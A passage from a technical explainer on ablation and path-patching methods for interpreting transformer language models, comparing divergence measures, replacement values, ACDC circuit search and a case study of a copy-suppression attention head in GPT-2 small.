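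The choice of measure mattered more for factual recall. On prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family. Earlier work had located factual recall at the last token of the subject. With token replacement, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect was larger at the middle tokens only when they combined noise with the logit difference.

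There is also no simple correction for converting results from one corruption method to the other. Noise gave peaks two to five times higher than token replacement in the factual recall experiments, but token replacement gave results up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and the logit difference, and consider the KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits. Their largest model had six billion parameters, and they did not test the ablation direction, which removes a component from a clean run instead of restoring it in a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one in a corrupted run recovers the answer, but removing one from a clean run changes nothing. If the job needs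 both heads, removing either breaks it, but restoring only one does not help. The counts in the table are therefore a poor guide to what an ablation would find. The argument about floors and ceilings still applies, because it depends only on how probabilities work.

### Computing several measures at once

Given results like these, Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures for every experiment. Most of the compute goes into running the model, and extra measures add little once the logits are available. Agreement among all the measures is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If they disagree, each may reflect a different part of what changed.

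They illustrate this with GPT-2 medium completing a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. As they patch later and later layers, the rank of the right answer changes sharply near layer 15 and barely changes anywhere else. Its probability jumps near layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. After that the log-probability levels off. Many layers contribute to the answer, but someone who used only the rank would credit layer 15, or layer 17 if they used only the probability. Rank and accuracy generally have this problem, because whichever component happens to push the answer over the threshold gets all the credit.

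They think the choice of measure matters most when a researcher is still searching for components and needs to give partial credit. When the researcher is testing a finished circuit, the question is closer to yes or no, and a correct circuit should pass on every measure.

### Zeros, means and borrowed outputs

An ablation score depends on both the measure and the replacement value, and each of the usual replacement values has its own problem.

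Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most components. A head might never output anything near zero in normal use, so later layers would not have been trained to handle it. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation "slightly more principled", but the average of many outputs may also be an output that never occurs. For example, if a head writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, a value that later layers never receive from it.

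Resampling avoids that problem because every replacement is a real output, but that output comes from the wrong prompt. Li and Janson give an extreme example with two inputs and two labels, where the model is always certain and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If we could remove only the component's information, a sensible model would answer 50–50, and the KL divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If we instead replace the component's output with its output on the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The component is equally important in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice of replacement.

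This makes resampling sensitive to how similar the prompts are. Li and Janson also studied a task called Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Its prompts all share one template, so a borrowed output comes from a position with nearly the same surrounding words. IOI has several templates, so a head's output at "store" in one prompt may be inserted where the other prompt has a comma. Li and Janson found that resampling gave relatively low scores on Greater-Than and high ones on IOI.

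Even mean ablation needs care when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson averaged each component's output separately at each position. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its final position is just that prompt's own output, so the ablation removes nothing there. To avoid this, they used a single shared average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a prompt that has the same wording but different names. Because almost every token matches, the replacement fits better with the model's other activations. However, someone has to design matching prompts for each task, which is hard for many tasks. For example, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later token by one position. The replacement also keeps some information about the original prompt, because the two prompts share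 most of their wording.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own method looks for the constant that does the least damage. Let $q_a$ be the next-token distribution when the component always outputs the constant $a$. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_a(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the task and $p$ is the clean distribution. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent on small batches of prompts.

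Let $g(a)$ be the average divergence when the constant $a$ replaces the component's output, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimizes it. Zero and mean ablation each give $g$ at one particular constant, so neither can score below $g(a^*)$. Resampling draws a random value $A$ independently of the prompt, so its expected score is the average of $g(A)$ over the draws, which can't be below the minimum either. Therefore $g(a^*)$ is the lowest score that any replacement carrying no information about the prompt can get. If another such replacement scores higher, the excess must come from misleading the later layers, since $a^*$ also loses all information about the prompt.

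Li and Janson compared six replacement values on IOI in GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time. They used the ranking from counterfactual ablation as a reference because they thought it was probably the best existing method where it could be used.

| Replacement value | Average KL divergence (nats) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled output | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
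| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual output | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation had to score lower than zero, mean and resample ablation, so we can't conclude anything from the order. But the average score with zeros is about 17 times the score with the optimal constant, which suggests that most of the zero-ablation score on this task comes from disruption. Zeros also change the ranking most, so dividing every zero-ablation score by a constant wouldn't correct the problem.

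For the median component, the optimal score is 88.9% of the counterfactual score, but the average optimal score is only 12% of the average counterfactual score. A small number of components must account for most of the difference between the averages, and their scores depend heavily on the choice of replacement.

The choice of replacement value can also change whether a whole circuit looks close to the best possible or poor. To test a circuit, Li and Janson ablated every connection outside it and measured how much the predictions changed. They compared the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits found by an automatic search. With optimal constants as replacements, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. With the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits whose divergence was 84% to 85% lower.

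Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since the hand-found circuit came from careful study and should score well. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because it assumes the hand-found circuit is nearly right, which is part of what such tests are meant to establish.

Li and Janson also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where earlier researchers had used Gaussian noise to remove the subject. They replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimized constant instead, then restored attention layers at the last token, five at a time. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The measured effect is therefore concentrated in a few layers with the constant, but small and spread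 across most layers with noise.

Like the mean, though, an optimal constant can preserve anything that stays the same across the test prompts. Suppose a head always writes the same vector, and that vector makes later layers raise the probability of names. The optimal constant is that vector, so the score is exactly zero, even though the model might fail without it. Zeroing the head would reveal the dependence. A low optimal score means that the component's variation across these prompts hardly affects the predictions, not that the model doesn't need the component.

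This is also why it is hard to name one correct replacement value. A matched counterfactual or an optimal constant is preferable for finding which heads carry the names in IOI. Deleting heads to make a model smaller amounts to setting them to zero or to some stored constant, so someone who plans to do that should measure the effect of the same replacement.

### Measures in use in 2026

In recent studies, the choice of measure mostly depends on the question. The logit difference is still standard for tasks with a known right answer and a known wrong one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which studies why circuit-finding methods give unstable results, uses the logit difference for IOI and for a task about matching single and double quotation marks. When the right or wrong answer isn't a single token, the paper uses a difference in probabilities.

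The same study also tried the KL divergence, which earlier work had recommended because it can apply to any task. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, rounding made the divergence infinite even with 64-bit arithmetic, so the main results use only the logit and probability differences. The experiments that did use the KL divergence led to qualitatively the same conclusions.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, which makes it convenient for studies that use strong interventions or pool many models. Dura and colleagues instead chose it because they expected worked reasoning to change the whole output distribution.

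Their experiments allow a small direct comparison between Jensen-Shannon divergence and their other measure, the logit margin. They used each measure to select a set of attention heads, then zeroed each set while the model attempted 32 maths problems with written reasoning. The intact model solved 21. It solved none when the heads chosen by Jensen-Shannon divergence were zeroed, and two when those chosen by logit margin were. On bare equations, the intact model solved 11, and zeroing either set reduced this to three. The two measures were about equally good at finding heads whose removal does damage, though the comparison used few problems and one small model.

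Open-ended text usually has no single right answer, so KL divergence remains the natural choice for measuring an ablation's effect on it, as in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core*.

### When the model is nearly certain

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026), Jia, Benton and Easley ran into a further weakness of whole-distribution measures while testing whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. They blocked attention from the answer tokens to the prompt, rather than ablating heads, so that the answer could depend only on the written reasoning. They then computed the KL divergence between the normal and blocked answer distributions. A large divergence should mean that the model was taking a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

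After being trained to repair faulty code, one model gave nearly deterministic answers. The divergence for this model depended strongly on the entropy of the normal answer distribution (how spread out its probabilities were), but did not consistently rise or fall with entropy. It seemed to reflect the model's confidence as well as the shortcut. A measure based on gradients (how sensitive the answer's loss is to small changes in each input token) varied much more smoothly over the same range.

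Although the study concerns chain-of-thought text, there is reason to expect similar trouble with ablated heads. The variance formula implies that a small logit change produces a smaller divergence when the clean model is confident. With a large change, the divergence can first rise with confidence and then fall sharply. For example, suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and an intervention always lowers the first token's logit by 5. The KL divergence is 1.81 nats if the clean probability of that token is 0.5, 2.42 if it is 0.81, and only 0.13 if it is 0.999, even though the logit difference changes by 5 in every case.

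Jia and colleagues also found a case where ranking two models by divergence gave the wrong order. AI judges found that, on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3% of the time. Blocking access to the reasoning produced a smaller divergence in Qwen3-8B, even though its higher acknowledgment rate would suggest that its answers depend more on its written reasoning. They conclude that the divergence alone is an unreliable guide to which model is more faithful, though they still consider KL scores useful when only a model's output probabilities are available.

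Ablation studies should therefore report how confident the clean model was. A head that scores 0.001 nats on one set of prompts and 0.1 on another may be doing the same thing on both. Comparing heads on the same prompts is safer than comparing scores across tasks or models, because every head is then measured against the same clean distributions.

### How large is a large score?

Even with a sensible measure and replacement value, a KL divergence of 0.03 nats doesn't mean much without knowing what other components score. Li and Janson's comparison gives averages over 156 components of GPT-2 small (144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers) but doesn't separate the two types. Because a KL divergence can't be negative, the average head would have scored highest if the MLP layers had contributed nothing to the total. It therefore scored at most 0.063 nats with zeros, 0.061 with resampling, 0.044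 with the mean and 0.0038 with the optimal constant.

The true averages for heads are probably lower. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP layer strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task, so it likely accounts for a good part of the total. A typical head may also score well below the average if a few heads have very high scores. By Pinsker's inequality, an average of 0.044 nats means that an ablation moves at most about 15 percentage points of probability per prompt on average. These figures are for one small model on IOI prompts, so they shouldn't serve as thresholds elsewhere.

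The cutoff of two standard deviations avoids a fixed threshold, but it makes each head's status depend on the other heads' scores. A few very large scores inflate the standard deviation and can push a moderately important head below the cutoff. If every head has a tiny effect, some may still exceed it. The cutoff is therefore useful for choosing which heads to examine next, but it can't establish that an effect is large enough to matter.

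A better approach is to compare the ablation with a control that should not have the effect in question. The simplest control is to ablate randomly chosen heads, but this can be too weak. In experiments with written reasoning, Dura and colleagues found that the model solved 12 of 32 problems after they zeroed random heads, but none after they zeroed the heads selected by Jensen-Shannon divergence. For a stricter control, they injected random activations, used Jensen-Shannon divergence to select heads by how the output responded, and zeroed those heads. The model then solved only four problems. Much of the gap between selected and random heads could therefore come from picking heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

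The controls were even more useful when the model had to answer directly, without written reasoning. The intact model solved ten problems. It solved four without the selected heads, five without random heads, and two without the heads chosen by their response to random activations. The drop from ten to four is less impressive given that removing random heads lowered the score nearly as much.

Experimenters can also match the control to the size of the intervention, as *Attention Mean Fields* did with its random subspace. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that matching on size isn't enough. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the directions the network uses, so it does less damage than a meaningful direction of the same length. The real intervention then looks special only because it disturbed the output more.

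Ferrara tests whether models can report changes to their own activations, and tries to separate noticing a particular change from noticing that something is wrong. For each intervention along a chosen direction, the design calls for a control that uses a random direction at the same place in the network, scaled until it has the same downstream effect. Ferrara measures how strongly the interventions affect the output by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the normal and altered next-token distributions.

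The same idea works for ablating a head:

1. Measure the average KL divergence caused by the ablation.
2. Add a random vector at the same place, and adjust its length until it causes the same average KL divergence.
3. Compare the two interventions on something else, such as the logit difference between Mary and John.

The third step needs a different measure because step 2 made the KL divergences equal. If the ablation lowers the logit difference far more than the random vector does, the head's effect is specific to choosing the name. If the two lower it by similar amounts, the ablation may just be a general disturbance. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the vector's length, which gives a first guess for the length in step 2. If the random vector causes a KL divergence of 0.001 nats and the ablation causes 0.04, the vector should be about 6.3 times longer.

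Matching on impact is difficult. Ferrara achieved it for only one of eight models. In a second model the control overshot, and the other six had random directions of a fixed length. An impact-matched control also can't show that a head's overall effect is large, because it is built to match that effect. It is the right control for testing whether the disturbance is specific to a task. To test whether removing the head disturbs the output more than an arbitrary change of the same length, a size-matched control is the right choice.

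## Ablating a component along chosen paths

Ablating a component removes what it wrote to the output and also changes what later components compute. Researchers can separate these two effects by passing the replacement for the component's output to some later parts of the network and the original output to the rest.

### How to cut a path

To ablate a component A along some of its routes to the output:

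1. Run the model on the prompt. Save every component's output and the scaling factor of the final normalization.
2. Get a replacement for A's output. If this is A's output on a second prompt, run the model on that prompt too.
3. Choose the receivers, meaning the places where the replacement will arrive. A receiver can be the final residual stream, a later head or an MLP layer.
4. Run the model on the original prompt again, giving each receiver the replacement and everything else A's clean output.
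5. For each later component, either recompute its output from what it now receives or hold it at its clean output.
6. Normalize the final stream, convert it to probabilities and compare them with the clean run.

Step 4 is easy because the residual stream is a sum. If a later component B would otherwise read the stream $r$, it can read this instead:

$$r' = r - a + \tilde a,$$

where $a$ is A's clean output and $\tilde a$ is the replacement. Only B's copy of the stream changes.

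The receiver can also be just one input of an attention head. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. For example, an experimenter can replace A's output in the keys of a later head and leave the queries and values clean.

The choices in steps 3 and 5 determine which effect the experiment measures.

| Effect of ablating A | Where the replacement arrives | Later components |
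|---|---|---|
| Total | All later components and the final stream | Recompute all |
| Direct | The final stream only | Hold all |
| Indirect | All later components, but not the final stream | Recompute all |
| Connection from A to B | B only | Recompute B and everything after it |
| Single path from A through B to the output | B only | Recompute B and hold the rest |

The last two rows differ if a third component, C, reads B's output. Recomputing C includes its response to the change in B, which holding C fixed leaves out. Either number could reasonably be called "the effect of A on B", so a paper needs to specify which components were held fixed.

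*Successor Heads* uses a shortcut to measure the indirect effect. The method ablates A as usual, then subtracts the replacement from the residual stream at the end of the model and adds A's clean output back.

Testing single connections takes many more runs than testing whole heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating each head in the ordinary way takes 144 runs. The model has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, or 28,512 connections if we count queries, keys and values separately, and each connection needs its own run.

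### Two heads that cancel

A model with two heads and two possible next tokens, "Mary" and "John", shows why the paths matter. Head A writes 1. Head B is a backup head that writes 1 minus what it receives from A. The logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John" by 2(A + B), where A and B stand for what the heads write. Ablating A means replacing its 1 with 0. The model has no normalization for now.

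| Where A is ablated | A at the output | A as B receives it | B writes | Logit gap | Probability of "Mary" | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (clean run) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Direct path only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.328 |
| Path to B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.130 |

Ablating A along every path leaves the model's output unchanged, because B compensates exactly. But ablating only the direct path makes the model give the two names equal probability, and ablating only the path to B makes it overconfident. The total effect can therefore be zero even when both path effects are well above zero.

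The KL divergences for the separate paths also don't add up to the total. Cutting the direct path lowers the logit gap by 2 and cutting the path to B raises it by 2, so these changes sum to zero. KL divergences are never negative, so they can't cancel. Here they sum to 0.458 nats, which isn't the effect of any ablation of A. The two divergences alone don't show whether the paths oppose or reinforce each other, so it helps to report the signed change in the logit gap as well.

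The effect of cutting a path also depends on which other paths are already cut. In the intact model, cutting the path to B raises the divergence from 0 to 0.130. If the direct path is already cut, cutting the path to B lowers the divergence from 0.328 to 0.

The right number to use depends on the question. We can see from the total effect that deleting A would not change this prediction. But we need the direct effect to see that A supplies the whole logit gap in the clean run, when B writes nothing.

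### Freezing or recomputing the final normalization

The experimenter has to choose whether the final normalization uses the clean run's scaling factor or a new one. This choice can change a path score by a factor of ten.

Suppose the final stream in the two-head model has two entries. The first is A + B. The second comes from a third component, C, and is always 1. The model divides the stream by its root mean square, and the logit gap is twice the first entry of the result. In the clean run the stream is (1, 1), its root mean square is 1, and the gap is 2 as before.

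Cutting the path to B makes the stream (2, 1). With the scaling factor frozen at 1, the gap is 4 and the KL divergence is 0.130. If the model recomputes the factor, it divides by 1.58, so the gap falls to 2.53 and the divergence to 0.013. The direct cut gives a divergence of 0.328 either way, because it makes the first entry zero, and the entry stays zero after rescaling.

Recomputing the factor can also create an effect where freezing it gives none. C adds nothing to either token's logit, so its direct effect is zero when the factor is frozen. If we recompute the factor after removing C, the remaining stream (1, 0) has a smaller root mean square, so the gap grows to 2.83 and the divergence is 0.029.

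Freezing is better for measuring what each component contributes to the logits, because the contributions then add up. Recomputing is better for predicting what the real model would output. Olsson and colleagues point out that if two heads do similar things, the rescaling that comes with recomputing can mask the importance of each. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They freeze the normalization and the attention weights while scoring neurons by gradients, but test the resulting circuits on the original model.

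### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their IOI study, where they replaced one head's output only in the queries, keys or values of chosen later heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. The experimenter lists the paths thought to matter for a behaviour, then feeds the original prompt to those paths and a second prompt to all the others. If the list is right, the output should stay the same.

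They explain this with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Written out in full, the network has one copy of the input for each path:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

Normally all four copies are the same prompt. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we change $x_3$ to the second prompt and leave the other three unchanged. An ordinary ablation of $f_0$ would change $x_1$ as well. Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, so their software reuses any calculation that several paths share.

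The score compares the damage from replacing the unlisted paths with the damage from replacing all of them:

$$\text{proportion explained}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta(\text{original},\ \text{unlisted paths replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta(\text{original},\ \text{all paths replaced})]}.$$

$\delta$ can be the KL divergence or the absolute difference in loss. The proportion can be negative, because replacing some paths can do more damage than replacing all of them. In the two-head model the proportion is undefined, because replacing all the paths does no damage.

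Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In this account, a head in an earlier layer first marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the position to copy from. The researchers studied a two-layer model with no MLP layers and measured its loss on ordinary web text. On their scale, 0% means the loss is as high as when every path through the two induction heads is replaced.

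The simplest version of the account explained 64.1% of the effect when applied only to the values, 48.7% when applied only to the queries, 53.3% when applied only to the keys, and 28.2% when applied to all three at once. The unexplained parts of the three separate tests add up to 133.9%, but the joint test left only 71.8% unexplained. The two-head model showed the same failure to add up, but this result comes from a trained network and uses a different measure.

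Attention patterns suggested that some heads use several recent tokens, so they added paths for this. With these and some other additions, the joint figure rose to 55.2%. They then looked for the tokens where the patched model still went wrong. One text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and later the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". But it tended to have a higher loss on words that had appeared earlier in the text, such as "Newport" itself. This suggested that one of the two heads also promotes earlier tokens whether or not they continue a repeated pattern. With paths added for this effect, the final list explained 73.5%.

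A high score means only that the listed paths are enough to produce the behaviour, and other paths may also produce it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. If five identical components vote, any three of them explain the result perfectly, although the other two vote as well. They also tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the model should continue with a larger number. Leaving 8 of the 144 heads intact recovered 98.0% by their measure, but the other 136 heads may still contribute to the behaviour.

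### Keeping the attention patterns fixed

Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation, which keeps the clean run's attention patterns. This is a form of path-based ablation with a fixed set of receivers. The zeroed output reaches the final residual stream, the MLP layers and the values of later heads, but not their queries or keys.

In a model without MLP layers, fixing the attention patterns makes the result easy to interpret, because each head is then a linear function of the residual stream. Zeroing a head subtracts exactly the logit terms that pass through it, apart from the effect of the final normalization. Olsson and colleagues explain that MLP layers make the result harder to interpret. Removing a head can shift the input to some neurons and disrupt them even if the head had no meaningful role there. An MLP layer might also rely on two heads but work reasonably well with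 either one.

The method can miss a head's main effect. The early head in the induction account matters because the induction head uses its marks to determine where to attend. If we hold the attention patterns fixed, the induction head still attends to the right place after we zero the early head, so the ablation leaves out the path that makes the early head useful.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used both full and pattern-preserving ablations to test whether particular heads make a model's predictions a worse match for human reading times. They report similar results from both. Their models had at most 410 million parameters and they measured fit to reading times, so the two ablations could still differ in how they change next-token probabilities.

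### Searching for connections automatically

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in 2023 to automate the testing of connections, since a model can have thousands, too many to test by hand. ACDC starts with the whole network and cuts one connection at a time by replacing the connection's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the cut raises the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distribution by less than a threshold, ACDC leaves the connection cut. Otherwise, it restores the connection. The connections that remain form the circuit.

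In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The paper's formula compares the divergence itself with the threshold, but the finished circuits have divergences more than 100 times the threshold, so the test must apply to the increase in divergence from each cut.

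That difference matters for interpreting a circuit because the threshold doesn't limit the total damage. For the 410-million-parameter model, the threshold was 0.000251 nats, and ACDC cut about 77,000 of the 80,581 connections. If each cut had added just under the threshold, the total would have been about 19 nats. The actual total was 0.29 nats, so the average cut added far less than the threshold.

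The order in which ACDC tests connections can also change the circuit it finds. Suppose it runs on the two-head model (without normalization) with a threshold of 0.2. If it tests the path from A to B first, cutting that path adds 0.130 to the divergence, so ACDC keeps the cut. Cutting A's direct path then returns the divergence to zero, so ACDC keeps that cut too, and the circuit contains no connection from A. If ACDC tests the direct path first, the cut adds 0.328, so it restores the connection. It then cuts the path to B and ends with a circuit that includes A's direct path and has a divergence of 0.130. The circuit without A has the lower divergence, but it omits the head that supplies the whole logit gap in the clean run.

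In trained networks, too, one run of ACDC finds a circuit that works, but there may be many others. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search three times on fresh examples of the same kind. In their largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on another search's test examples as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

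Faster methods estimate every connection's effect from gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones. For the largest model, one such method, EAP-IG, found circuits with 2% accuracy at the size where ACDC's had 88%. With five times as many connections, EAP-IG's circuits reached 60%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ranking connections independently can select ones that don't form a working path.

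### Testing connections or whole components

The same circuit can get very different scores in edge-level and node-level tests. An edge-level test keeps only the selected connections clean. A node-level test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps clean every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection.

For example, suppose a circuit for the two-head model contains the connections from A and B to the output, but not the one from A to B. The edge-level test cuts the path from A to B and gives a divergence of 0.130. The node-level test gives a divergence of zero because A belongs to the circuit, so the test leaves that path intact.

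Miller and colleagues warned in 2024 that circuit scores are sensitive to the ablation method. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much the choice between a node-level and an edge-level test matters. They ran the copying task with tokens from four frequency bands and with a mixture of all four, and took the connections that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. Depending on the model, this shared core had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 in the node-level test and 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

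Node-level scores are enough to support claims about which components a task needs, but testing how those components connect requires the edge-level test, because the node-level test lets information flow through connections that the circuit supposedly doesn't use.

The choice of replacement value also affects results when connections are ablated. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core, added the connections that ACDC had selected in only one of the five conditions, and tested the result on that condition. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 0.756 when the cut connections carried values from a corrupted prompt, by 0.141 when they carried means and by 0.004 when they carried zeros. With zeros, the larger models barely worked, so it was hard to tell whether the extra connections helped.

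### Direct and indirect effects of a successor head

Path-based ablation can also show that a head has different functions along different paths. *Successor Heads* compares the paths for one head in Pythia-1.4B, using 128 passages of 512 tokens. The table repeats the three shares given earlier and adds those for the indirect effect and the direct effect under mean ablation. Each is the share of the head's reduction in loss that came from continuing sequences.

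| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

The choice between mean and resample ablation changes each share by at most about five percentage points. Switching from the direct to the indirect effect lowers the share for continuing sequences by at least 27 points, so this behaviour accounts for much of the head's direct effect on the output but little of its effect through later components. Another behaviour, promoting items that come later in a sequence than one already mentioned, accounts for a similar share of both effects (10% of the direct and 11% of the indirect effect with resample ablation).

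The paper takes the low indirect shares as some evidence that the head's downstream effects matter little for continuing sequences. The shares alone can't establish this, because the direct and indirect shares are percentages of different totals. If the head's whole indirect benefit were six times its direct benefit, 5.8% of the indirect benefit would be more than 33% of the direct benefit. The shares for the total effect give better support, because they are much closer to the direct shares than to the indirect ones, as we would expect if the direct effect were larger. This is only a rough argument, since effects along different paths need not add up to the total effect.

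### States that no normal run produces

A path-based ablation gives different parts of the network inconsistent versions of the same component's output. In a normal run of the two-head model, B writes 1 minus A, so A + B is always 1 and the logit gap is always 2. The path cuts produce gaps of 0 and 4, which no prompt could produce in a normal run. One could object that the scores of 0.328 and 0.130 therefore don't describe the actual model.

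This is a good reason to use the total effect, rather than a path effect, to predict what the model would do without the component. But a path effect can still show how the network produces its normal output. A supplies the whole logit gap in the clean run, and we need an artificial intervention to see this because B always makes up for the loss of A in normal runs.

How much to trust the result depends on the receiver. For a direct effect with frozen normalization, the only step before the softmax that receives the inconsistent mixture is a matrix multiplication, which acts on each component's contribution separately. The logits therefore change by exactly the difference between A's contribution and the replacement's. An MLP layer or an attention head can respond to an unfamiliar mixture in ways it never does in normal use, so effects that pass through several such receivers deserve less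 trust.

Ordinary ablations have a milder version of the same problem, since they too can mix outputs from two prompts.

To reduce this problem, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the same second prompt for every path they cut. They give the example of three components that compute the same function, followed by one that averages their outputs. If the three outputs come from a single second prompt, the average is a value that the network would produce on that prompt, but if they come from different prompts, it may be a value that the network never produces. Using one prompt makes the cut paths consistent with each other, though they can still conflict with the paths that carry the original prompt.

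It also helps if the second prompt resembles the first. In the number experiment, GPT-2 small originally gave 88.1% of the probability to number continuations. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads with those from a prompt with added noise, this fell to 26.9%. When they used a prompt with a different number instead, it stayed at 88.1%, even though the KL divergence was larger (3.11 nats rather than 2.33). The second intervention changed which number the model predicted without stopping it from predicting numbers. A large divergence therefore doesn't by itself mean that an intervention has pushed the network into a state where it no longer works.

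An experimenter can compare the inputs that receivers inside the network get under the cut with the range they get on ordinary prompts. The experimenter can also check the result by repeating the cut with several second prompts. If the effect appears with only one of them, that particular mixture may be causing it rather than the path.

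## A case study: one attention head in GPT-2 Small

On the Mary and John prompts, head L10H7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al.) argues that the head is useful on ordinary text, and that these prompts are a case where its usual behavior hurts the prediction. The paper's main estimate is that this explanation covers 76.9% of the head's effect, but other choices of measure and test gave results from 25% to 95%.

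### What the head does

Given the text "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 Small's earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love". This raises the probability of other tokens, including the correct one, "war". With the head ablated, the model predicts "love" again. The team call this sequence of copying, attention and suppression "copy suppression".

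The same rule applies to the Mary and John prompts. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so L10H7 lowers its logit. Copying is correct here, so the head makes the prediction worse.

To find out what the head does on ordinary text, the team mean-ablated it on OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had its greatest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They counted a position as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

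- One of the ten tokens the model rated most likely just before the head was already in the text.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled positions met all three conditions. The team used the logit lens to read the model's prediction partway through the network, multiplying the residual stream at that point by the unembedding matrix.

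A sample of the cases where the head helped most could be unrepresentative, so the team also examined its weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to that token alone. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. The exceptions were often function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, the same was true in 78.2% of the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention.

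The head also suppresses close variants of the token it attends to. In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed more, usually a variant such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

### The direct path

The team next asked which paths carry the head's effect. They replaced the head's output with its mean along chosen paths and measured the loss on OpenWebText and the KL divergence from the clean predictions. Most of the effect on loss came through the direct path from the head to the logits.

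They concluded that explaining the direct path would cover the head's main role, and that the KL divergence rose with the loss closely enough to be a reasonable measure of success. They therefore used mean ablation of the direct effect as the baseline for everything that follows. In this ablation, later components still receive the head's real output.

The absolute size of this effect is unclear. The loss axis on the paper's chart of these paths spans only 0.014 nats, but according to a footnote, ablating the head's direct effect raises the loss by more than 0.05.

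### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

An ordinary ablation would show that the head matters, but not that copy suppression is the reason. The team therefore designed an ablation that keeps copy suppression and removes everything else the head does. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should hardly change.

At each position, the head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it can attend to, weighted by attention. The test restricts this sum in two ways:

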